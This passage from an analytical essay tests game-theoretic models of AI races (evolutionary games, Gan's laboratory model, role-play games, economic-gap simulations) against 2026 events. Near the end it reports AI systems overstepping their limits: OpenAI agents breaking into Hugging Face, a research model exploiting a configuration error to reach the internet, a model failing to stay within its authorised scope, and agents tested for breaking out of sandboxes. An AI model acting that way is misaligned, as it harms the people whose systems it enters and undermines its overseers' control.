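Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. Even then, the result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again.

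Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the effect to a fear of falling behind, but the scoring may be enough to explain it. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can choose Unsafe without risk and still earn the extra 1.4 points a round. In a real race, a competitor who is behind could cause an accident through carelessness whether or not they win.

So the experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, and little to the idea that a higher private risk makes people careful. It can't show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't test models in which a disaster hurts everyone, such as Tan's or Fudenberg and Koh's.

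### Strategies that spread by imitation

People may also reach an equilibrium without reasoning their way to it, if they copy whatever seems to work. *Evolutionary game theory* studies this process. Its standard equation, the *replicator equation*, describes a large population in which a share $x_i$ uses strategy $i$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

Here $f_i$ is the average payoff of strategy $i$ against the current population, and $\bar f$ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy spreads when its payoff is above average and shrinks when its payoff is below average.

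Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply evolutionary game theory to a race for "AI supremacy" in some field. Teams need $W$ rounds of development to win a prize $B$, and unsafe teams work $s$ times as fast. With probability $p$, an unsafe team suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. If the prize is large and the race is short, little else matters. Measured as an average per round, in units of $B/W$, the payoffs are then:

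| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | $1/2$ | $0$ |
| Unsafe team | $(1-p)s$ | $(1-p)s/2$ |

Let $s=1.5$ and $p=0.6$, and suppose half the teams are safe. A safe team earns 0.25 on average and an unsafe one 0.45. The replicator equation gives the rate of change in the share of safe teams as $0.5\times(0.25-0.35)=-0.05$, so the share is falling at 5 percentage points per unit of time. Safe teams earn less than unsafe ones however many of them there are, so they eventually die out. Every team then earns 0.3, although each would earn 0.5 if all were safe.

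At higher risks, the result depends on where the population starts:

| Chance of a setback | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe | Safety spreads if the safe share is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | Never |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | Never |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 18% |

Han and colleagues instead use a small population in which teams sometimes copy a less successful team or try something new. This population can jump from one outcome to the other, and it tends to settle on safety when the share in the last column is below one half. That happens when $p>1-1/(3s)$, which is 78 percent in this example. Safety is better for the teams as a group when $p>1-1/s$, or 33 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation of short races is useful only between these two values, because it would hold back worthwhile development below 33 percent and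 teams become safe without it above 78 percent.

The lower value depends on how the model treats time. Payoffs are averaged per round, so teams that finish in two thirds of the time count as earning 50 percent more, as if they could immediately start another such race. If a technology can be won only once and the teams do not mind waiting, two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe ones but also risk a setback. Safety is then better for them as a group at any level of risk. The payoffs also leave out harm to anyone else, which would strengthen the case for regulation.

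Their model also includes teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. This doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe rival keeps the lead it gained in the first round. Copying works well in a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the final prize. Han and colleagues find that teams in a long race can be too careful, and that regulators should then encourage risk.

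That advice relies partly on an odd assumption. In their payoffs, only always-unsafe teams can suffer a setback, even though a copying team with an unsafe rival is unsafe in every round but the first. If regulators never detect unsafe work, copying teams gain the advantage in a very long race once the risk exceeds 25 percent, while unsafe development remains better for the group up to 50 percent. If copying teams faced the same risk as the rivals they copy, both thresholds would be 50 percent, and regulators would have no reason to encourage risk-taking in this case.

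The 2026 experiment takes its speeds and payoffs per round from this model. By the thresholds above, people should mostly have chosen Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent and mostly Safe at 90 percent, but they behaved almost identically at both levels. The comparison is rough because losers faced no risk in the experiment. But Fernández Domingos and Han also say that behaviour differed from the original model's predictions, especially because many people started with Unsafe and then reacted to their rival.

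Other papers from Han's group had added rewards and penalties, voluntary safety commitments and differences between teams. Fernández Domingos and Han instead changed the strategies, and their new model has four: always safe, always unsafe, start safe and then copy, and start unsafe and then copy. When imitation closely follows success, always unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10 percent, start unsafe and then copy at 60 percent, and start safe and then copy at 90 percent.

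This model reproduces the differences between the versions of the experiment, but only after Fernández Domingos and Han make imitation so noisy that payoffs matter little. With their best-fitting values, a player who sees a strategy that earns 50 points more adopts it with a probability of only 62 percent, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random. They chose both the strategies and the noise level after seeing data, so the fit isn't a hold-out test.

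The researchers made one real prediction. The revised model implied that a lower maximum risk would produce a clearer difference, so they added the 10 percent version, and people did choose Unsafe more often in it. But almost any theory would have predicted more risk-taking when the risk is so much smaller. The model also can't explain an effect of falling behind, because none of its four strategies depends on who is ahead.

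### Role-play with states and companies

The players in these experiments can choose between only two actions, whereas governments and companies can also spy, sign treaties, seize factories or go to war. The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* allows all of this. Usually two teams play states, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team divides up its research capacity and takes up to two policy actions that it invents itself, some of them in secret. A facilitator decides the results, often using dice.

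*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, companies almost always raced one another. States and companies stole each other's research through cyberattacks, and in quite a few games the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy that AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it.

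Some of this agrees with the models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, firms find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide their progress. The games also feature moves that many models leave out, above all theft and sabotage. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Modellers should therefore be cautious about assuming that a laboratory can keep its lead.

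However, the games are weak evidence of how often real laboratories would do these things. The designers wrote a race into the rules. They gave teams victory conditions, made progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, and arranged the game so that companies get ahead unless governments act early. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They worked largely from memory, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games.

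The players weren't a random sample of decision-makers either. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, and existing groups had requested the other 38. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to. Such players may have been unusually cautious, which would make their refusal to wait more striking, but they may also have been acting out the race they feared. The facilitators found that players, mostly Europeans and Americans, were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so the finding that "China" took safety at least as seriously as "the United States" is weak evidence about China.

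A session of Intelligence Rising also has a known last turn. A team that waits on that turn gives up its chance of victory, and its rivals have no later turn in which to reward it for waiting or punish it for rushing, so the grim trigger that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't work there. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by ending their races at random. Running Intelligence Rising with the same rule would show how much of the teams' haste comes from knowing when the game ends.

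## Fitting the models to AI and comparing them with the record

Researchers who run an experiment know the payoffs because they chose them. A forecaster who applies the same models to AI laboratories must estimate the payoffs from outside. She can calibrate a model by choosing numbers that make its results match what she observes, but very different sets of numbers may match equally well.

### What a forecaster can observe

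| What the model needs | What outsiders can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores of released models, and indices that combine them | Unreleased models |
| Effort | Chips and data centres | How a laboratory divides its computing power between research, safety and customers |
| Reward | Revenue and company valuations | How much more the winner will earn than the runner-up |
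| Gap between rivals | The gap between released models | The gap between the models they use internally |
| Danger | Incidents that companies disclose | The chance of a catastrophe |
| Plans | Published policies | What a laboratory would do if its rival slowed down |

Companies withhold some of the hidden entries on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive for the company to publish. Nobody inside or outside the companies knows the chance of a catastrophe. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent, and a forecaster who puts it at 75 percent if AI takes off with almost no safety effort. These are estimates of different things, but a modeller has to choose a number.

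### Why Gan's laboratories hurry

Gan's model of three laboratories shows how much a calibration can depend on such choices. Each laboratory puts a constant share of its computing power into research, and that share determines the month $T_n$ in which it finishes. Its payoff is

$$e^{-H}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi p_n+B).$$

The first factor is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, and the second discounts the future at a rate $r$ of 0.25 percent a month. $\Pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership, $p_n$ is the laboratory's chance of winning it, and $B$ is what the laboratory is worth without the prize. A logistic contest function, like the one Emery-Xu and colleagues use, turns differences in finishing dates into chances of winning.

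If all the laboratories take a month longer, safety researchers have more time to learn, which lowers the danger at every later stage. But the world also spends another month exposed to the models that already exist. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard the *value of a month*, $V$. When $N$ laboratories choose separately, they stop speeding up at the point where

$$V=r+(N-1)r+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

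Here $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, which Gan sets at one half, and $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. The three terms are the three reasons to hurry:

| Reason | Size, percent a month |
|---|---|
| Money now is worth more than money later | 0.25 |
| A catastrophe would also ruin the other laboratories, and each laboratory ignores their loss | 0.50 |
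| Finishing earlier improves the odds of winning the prize | 7.5 |

Under a common rule, only the first reason remains, so the laboratories accept another month of delay if it lowers total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. Racing laboratories accept it only if the reduction is at least about 8.3 points.

Gan chose $\kappa$ to reproduce the racing pace he had assumed, so the 7.5 is what the first two reasons leave unexplained rather than a measurement. With this $\kappa$, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Anything else that makes laboratories hurry, such as impatient investors or a founder's belief that his own AI will be the safest, would also be counted in the third row, so the calibration can't test whether competition for the prize causes the race.

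He then removes the reasons one at a time. The duration in the third row follows from his formula:

| What the laboratories respond to | Computing power for research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three reasons | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but each counts the full danger of its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
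| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate the race from the common rule. If the laboratories first count the full danger, the risk falls by 42 points, and removing the contest then lowers it by the other 27. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm it does gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize. Gan reports both orders and their average, which attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

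The laboratories can reach the end under the common rule, despite its very small research share, because installed computing power keeps growing and is almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months. Gan assumes that this growth continues however slowly AI improves. If investors stopped paying for chips because new models rarely appeared, the laboratories would need much longer than 69 months under the common rule, or would have to choose a larger research share.

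### Moving the numbers nobody can observe

A forecaster can find out how much an unobserved number matters by changing it, leaving the others alone and solving the model again. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*. Gan's gives these results for racing laboratories, with the duration in the fourth row again worked out from his formula:

| Change | Computing power for research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
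|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Head starts matter half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Head starts matter twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Safety research is 25 percent more productive | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% |
| Safety research is 25 percent less productive | 95% | 14.6 months | 89% |

The longest duration is twice the shortest, although the chips and the technology are the same in every row. Halving $\pi$ has the same effect on the result as halving the effect of a head start, because only the product of $\kappa$ and $\pi$ enters the equation. So a forecaster who knew the laboratories' research shares still couldn't tell whether the laboratories were racing for a large prize that depends little on speed or a smaller one that depends heavily on it.

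The assumed chance of catastrophe also affects how much of the race the contest explains. If Gan lowers that chance at full speed from 75 to 25 percent and fits the model again, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, and the ignored losses explain more. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even if finishing first earned them nothing. A forecaster who used the survey medians of 5 to 10 percent would therefore not need a contest to explain the race. Gan reasonably replies that his figure should be higher than an estimate that doesn't assume a full-speed takeoff, but nobody knows how much higher.

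A better test of a fitted model is a prediction it wasn't fitted to. With four or five laboratories and the same value of $\kappa$, the laboratories in Gan's model put 95 percent of their computing power into research and 5 percent into safety, leaving nothing for customers. Five developers of leading models signed the White House Accord, and all of them serve customers. The mismatch is probably because the model's payoffs leave out what customers pay. Because of this omission, forecasters shouldn't use the model to predict how laboratories divide their computing power today.

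### Gan's reading of the White House Accord

Because the accord doesn't limit speed, all three reasons to hurry remain, and Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. He adds that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail too. If one laboratory cut its research to the common rule's level, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule achieves when it binds everyone.

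He does expect audits to lower the risk if they make laboratories put more effort into safety. But when he raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories respond by raising research to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

This reading follows almost directly from how he set up the game. His laboratories choose one research share and keep it, so an auditor's discovery can't make them stop, and they can't reward or punish one another for what auditors reveal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and outside monitoring may help them slow down together. The two models therefore differ on whether audits could help laboratories keep to a speed limit they agreed on later.

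### Gaps between two economies

The next model is about who stays ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, follows the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI ($x$), how widely they use it ($z$) and their hardware ($h$). Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change at the rates

$$\dot x=\lambda_x x+\beta\min(z,h),\qquad \dot z=\lambda_z z+\rho x-\tau\max(z-h,0),\qquad \dot h=\lambda_h h+\mu y.$$

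A negative $\lambda$ means a gap tends to close by itself, for example because rivals copy the technology. A positive $\lambda_x$ means better AI helps the frontrunner build better AI. The frontrunner also learns from using its AI ($\beta$), better AI has more uses ($\rho$), and a shortage of hardware limits its use ($\tau$). The last equation adds what the frontrunner buys with its higher income, where $y$ is the income gap.

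When hardware is plentiful and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are negative, a lead grows if $\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z$. Suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close by itself at 20 percent a year, so $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, $\beta\rho$ is 0.01 and the laggard catches up. If both are 0.3, $\beta\rho$ is 0.09 and the frontrunner pulls away.

Sytsma has little data on these parameters, so he draws them at random from wide ranges and runs the model 4,000 times. The gaps close in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, one economy's income reaches a hundred times the other's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead reinforces itself, but so slowly that the frontrunner is on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

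The share of runs that end in a hundredfold gap depends mostly on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$. Sytsma draws it from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in about five eighths of the runs. Roughly 78 percent of those runs end in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the runs where $\lambda_x$ is negative. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from assuming that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains a lasting advantage over the rival. A forecaster who disagrees with the last assumption will get a very different share of hundredfold gaps.

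Sytsma also imposes restrictions on the frontrunner's research and hardware once its income is five times the laggard's. Among runs that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap, the strongest restrictions prevent it in 93 percent of those with a negative $\lambda_x$ but only 12 percent of those with a positive $\lambda_x$. The economies in this model don't make choices, however, so the frontrunner can't stockpile chips in anticipation of restrictions. Sytsma describes conditions under which leads grow and says he isn't forecasting when AGI will arrive.

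### How to tell whether a simulation contains a game

Sytsma does not call his equations a game, but the preprint *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (Montgomery, 2024) uses the term for a simulation of five countries. A reader can check such a claim by identifying each player's choices and payoffs, then testing whether each choice is a best response.

In Montgomery's code, a country with development level $p$ and investment $q$ earns a profit of

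$$p\,(10{,}000\,e^{1-q}-10\,e^{q}).$$

Investment ranges from 0 to 2. With $p=1$, the profit is 27,173 if the country invests nothing, 14,900 at the level where the United States and China start (0.6), and 3,605 at the maximum. A country that cared only about this month's profit would invest nothing. Investment speeds up development by up to 10 percentage points a month, so a country that looked further ahead might invest if the later gains outweighed the present losses.

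Montgomery's countries don't make that comparison. They follow fixed rules with some randomness, and the code doesn't compute a best response or an equilibrium. A country with less than 10 percent of the market raises its investment by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.3, and one with more than 30 percent moves it randomly up or down by at most 0.1. Once one country's return is close to its ceiling, those far behind immediately raise their investment to the maximum.

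The same check can show which results come from the set-up. The United States reaches the ceiling in all ten runs and China in nine. Montgomery reads this as a slight American edge, but the two countries start with the same numbers and follow the same rules. India and Russia, which start with the lowest levels of development and investment, never reach it. Montgomery also lists as a finding the risk that countries drop out. In the code, a country can drop out only after a loss of more than 1,000, and with investment between 0 and 2 its profit is always positive, so no country can drop out.

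Fixed rules can still forecast well if they describe what governments do, but checking that requires data, and Montgomery doesn't compare the results with any. Fixed rules also can't show how a treaty would change investment, because the countries in the model would go on following the old rules. Gan's laboratories pass the check, because he searched numerically for research shares that would give a laboratory a higher payoff and found none.

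### The pace of progress

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 estimate is similar, at 14 points a year since September 2024.

The faster pace is consistent with a more intense race. In the memoryless race, another competitor or a larger prize brings the discovery forward, and both the number of serious laboratories and the expected value of AI have probably grown. But developers also learned to train models to reason at length before answering and spent far more on chips, which a single company with no rivals might also have done. The steady rise since then is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which racing firms always develop at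 full speed, but a straight line fits it equally well.

A better test would be a change in behaviour large enough to show in the index. The index rises 14 points a year, so an 11-day pause by every laboratory would reduce that rise by about 0.4 points. Epoch's score for o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, differs by that much between two editions of its tables. A forecaster could therefore detect a slowdown of many months in the index, but not the short pauses of 2026.

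### Whether laggards give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a small lead can drive a rival out of a race when the loser gets nothing. Small leads have not driven out rivals among the leading AI developers. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in early September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were clearly behind but kept releasing them. Xiaomi reported a score of about 46 on the index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

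These facts fit models in which second place is still profitable, and models in which a laggard can leapfrog its rivals because they can't see its work. But the lead can also alternate without any strategy. Suppose two equally capable laboratories each improve by one point a month and release a model every four months, with the second releasing two months after the first. The lead then switches every two months, even if neither laboratory knows that the other exists. Open-weight developers may also keep up by copying published methods, and some of them have other businesses that can pay for their models.

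The order of releases alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A forecaster would also need to know how laboratories change their spending after a rival pulls ahead. If a laggard cuts its research budget when the gap widens and raises it when the gap narrows, that would support the race models.

### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The change fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which only a firm with a lead can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, and Tan's, in which players expect a rival to go ahead if they wait. But a company that found its promise too expensive would also have had reason to cite its competitors.

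Events that summer came close to the kind of accident that could distinguish Tan's model from Fudenberg and Koh's. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

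Tan expects that a survivable accident would not slow a race, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms may pause until safety work catches up. OpenAI's behaviour looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Tan's argument covers only losses that all players share, and OpenAI also risked losses of its own. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued the company, and that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even a company without rivals would stop to repair systems that were breaking into other people's computers.

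The September pause would also have had little effect on a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, a delay of 11 days would lower that chance from 33.3 to 32.7 percent for a laboratory with two evenly matched rivals. So even in a model with a strong incentive to race, a laboratory could still accept a pause of this length if it prevented a modest loss.

Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been matching each other's restraint, but they may also have been reacting to the same kind of problem, since ITPro describes a wave of admissions of similar incidents after the Hugging Face attack. If Anthropic had kept its pause only as long as OpenAI kept its own, that would be better evidence of a strategic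 response.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A rise in perceived danger would explain the decision, but so would ordinary quality control, since customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions.

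### The matched pledges on outside evaluators

The best candidate for a strategic response is the pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the pledge first and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched it on September 12. Six days later, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, cited posts on the subject by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

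In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

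We would expect companies to match each other quickly in a stag hunt, where each player wants to do what the other does, or if visibility makes a rival more willing to slow down. A programme weaker than the pledge also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which a company gives up nothing by promising but gives up something by opening itself up. Public pressure explains both steps without a game-theoretic model. The companies made their promises soon after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord.

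A forecaster could distinguish between these explanations by watching when the companies change evaluators' access. If OpenAI expands access after Anthropic's evaluators publish their results, and Anthropic restricts its own evaluators' access when OpenAI does not expand access, the two companies are probably responding to each other. If both change their policies after lawsuits or new incidents, a model of how companies respond to governments will be more useful than a model of a race.

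### Safety, capability and openness

The models also predict what laboratories work on. Armstrong and colleagues expect close rivals to give up precautions, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect laboratories to shift more of a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed as the number of competitors grows. In Gan's model, laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

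In August, OpenAI shifted resources the other way, towards safety. This is consistent with the models, because each also predicts more caution when the perceived danger rises. Without a published breakdown of computing power, forecasters can't tell how large the shift was or whether it lasted. Evaluators inside the companies could measure it, but the tasks ITPro lists for OpenAI's four evaluators cover model behaviour and agent monitoring, not the division of computing power.

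In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the common rule's pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can then get ahead and each one's research advances the single frontier that endangers them all. He says real releases differ because they come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read what is published. An open-weight model also lets people use the finished product without showing them how to build the next one. The continued release of open-weight models alongside rapid progress is therefore not evidence against his result.

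His model doesn't explain why anyone would publish. A laboratory that published alone would lose its head start and get nothing in return. A laboratory that is behind has less to lose and may gain users, which fits the position of the open-weight developers. But a company that earns its money from phones or chips might give models away whether it was ahead or behind.

### If AI automates AI research

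Boise State Public Radio describes worries that companies are close to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously. Several of the models limit speed in a way that this would change. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, for example, can't develop faster than a speed of 1. The table shows what happens in their main example if AI doubles that limit, either alone or together with the speed of safety research. The danger rises with the frontier's distance above the safety threshold, at the same rate in every column:

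| | Original | Capability research doubles | Both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the frontier in a race | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed of the frontier if both firms pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effective hazard | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Range in which both racing and pacing are equilibria | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| Payoff from racing | 0.345 | 0.318 | 0.371 |
| Payoff from pacing | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

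Both outcomes remain possible in every column, so automation alone doesn't determine which one occurs. But if only capability research speeds up, a race moves the frontier four times as fast as pacing does, up from twice as fast. A wrong guess about the firms' expectations would then lead to a much larger forecast error. The race also becomes harder to leave, even though its payoff is lower, because a leader that slows down alone loses its lead sooner.

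Automation might lower the cost of research. In the memoryless race, halving the cost of every rate of work would cut the expected wait by almost half, the same reduction as doubling the prize.

Gan already assumes that better models speed up research tenfold, and his results depend on that number. Under his formula, laboratories that put half their computing power into research would need 18 months with the tenfold speedup, 30 months with no speedup, and 12 months if research became a hundred times as fast by the end.

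The laboratories might not keep their research share at half, though. When Gan directly shortens the period to 12 months and leaves the value of a head start unchanged, they raise research to 95 percent of their computing power and finish in 9.4 months. His calibration assumes that safety research doesn't speed up as models improve, so a faster takeoff leaves less time to learn how to control them. If AI sped up safety research as much as capability research, the danger would be lower, but a forecaster would need to measure the two speed-ups separately to say by how much.
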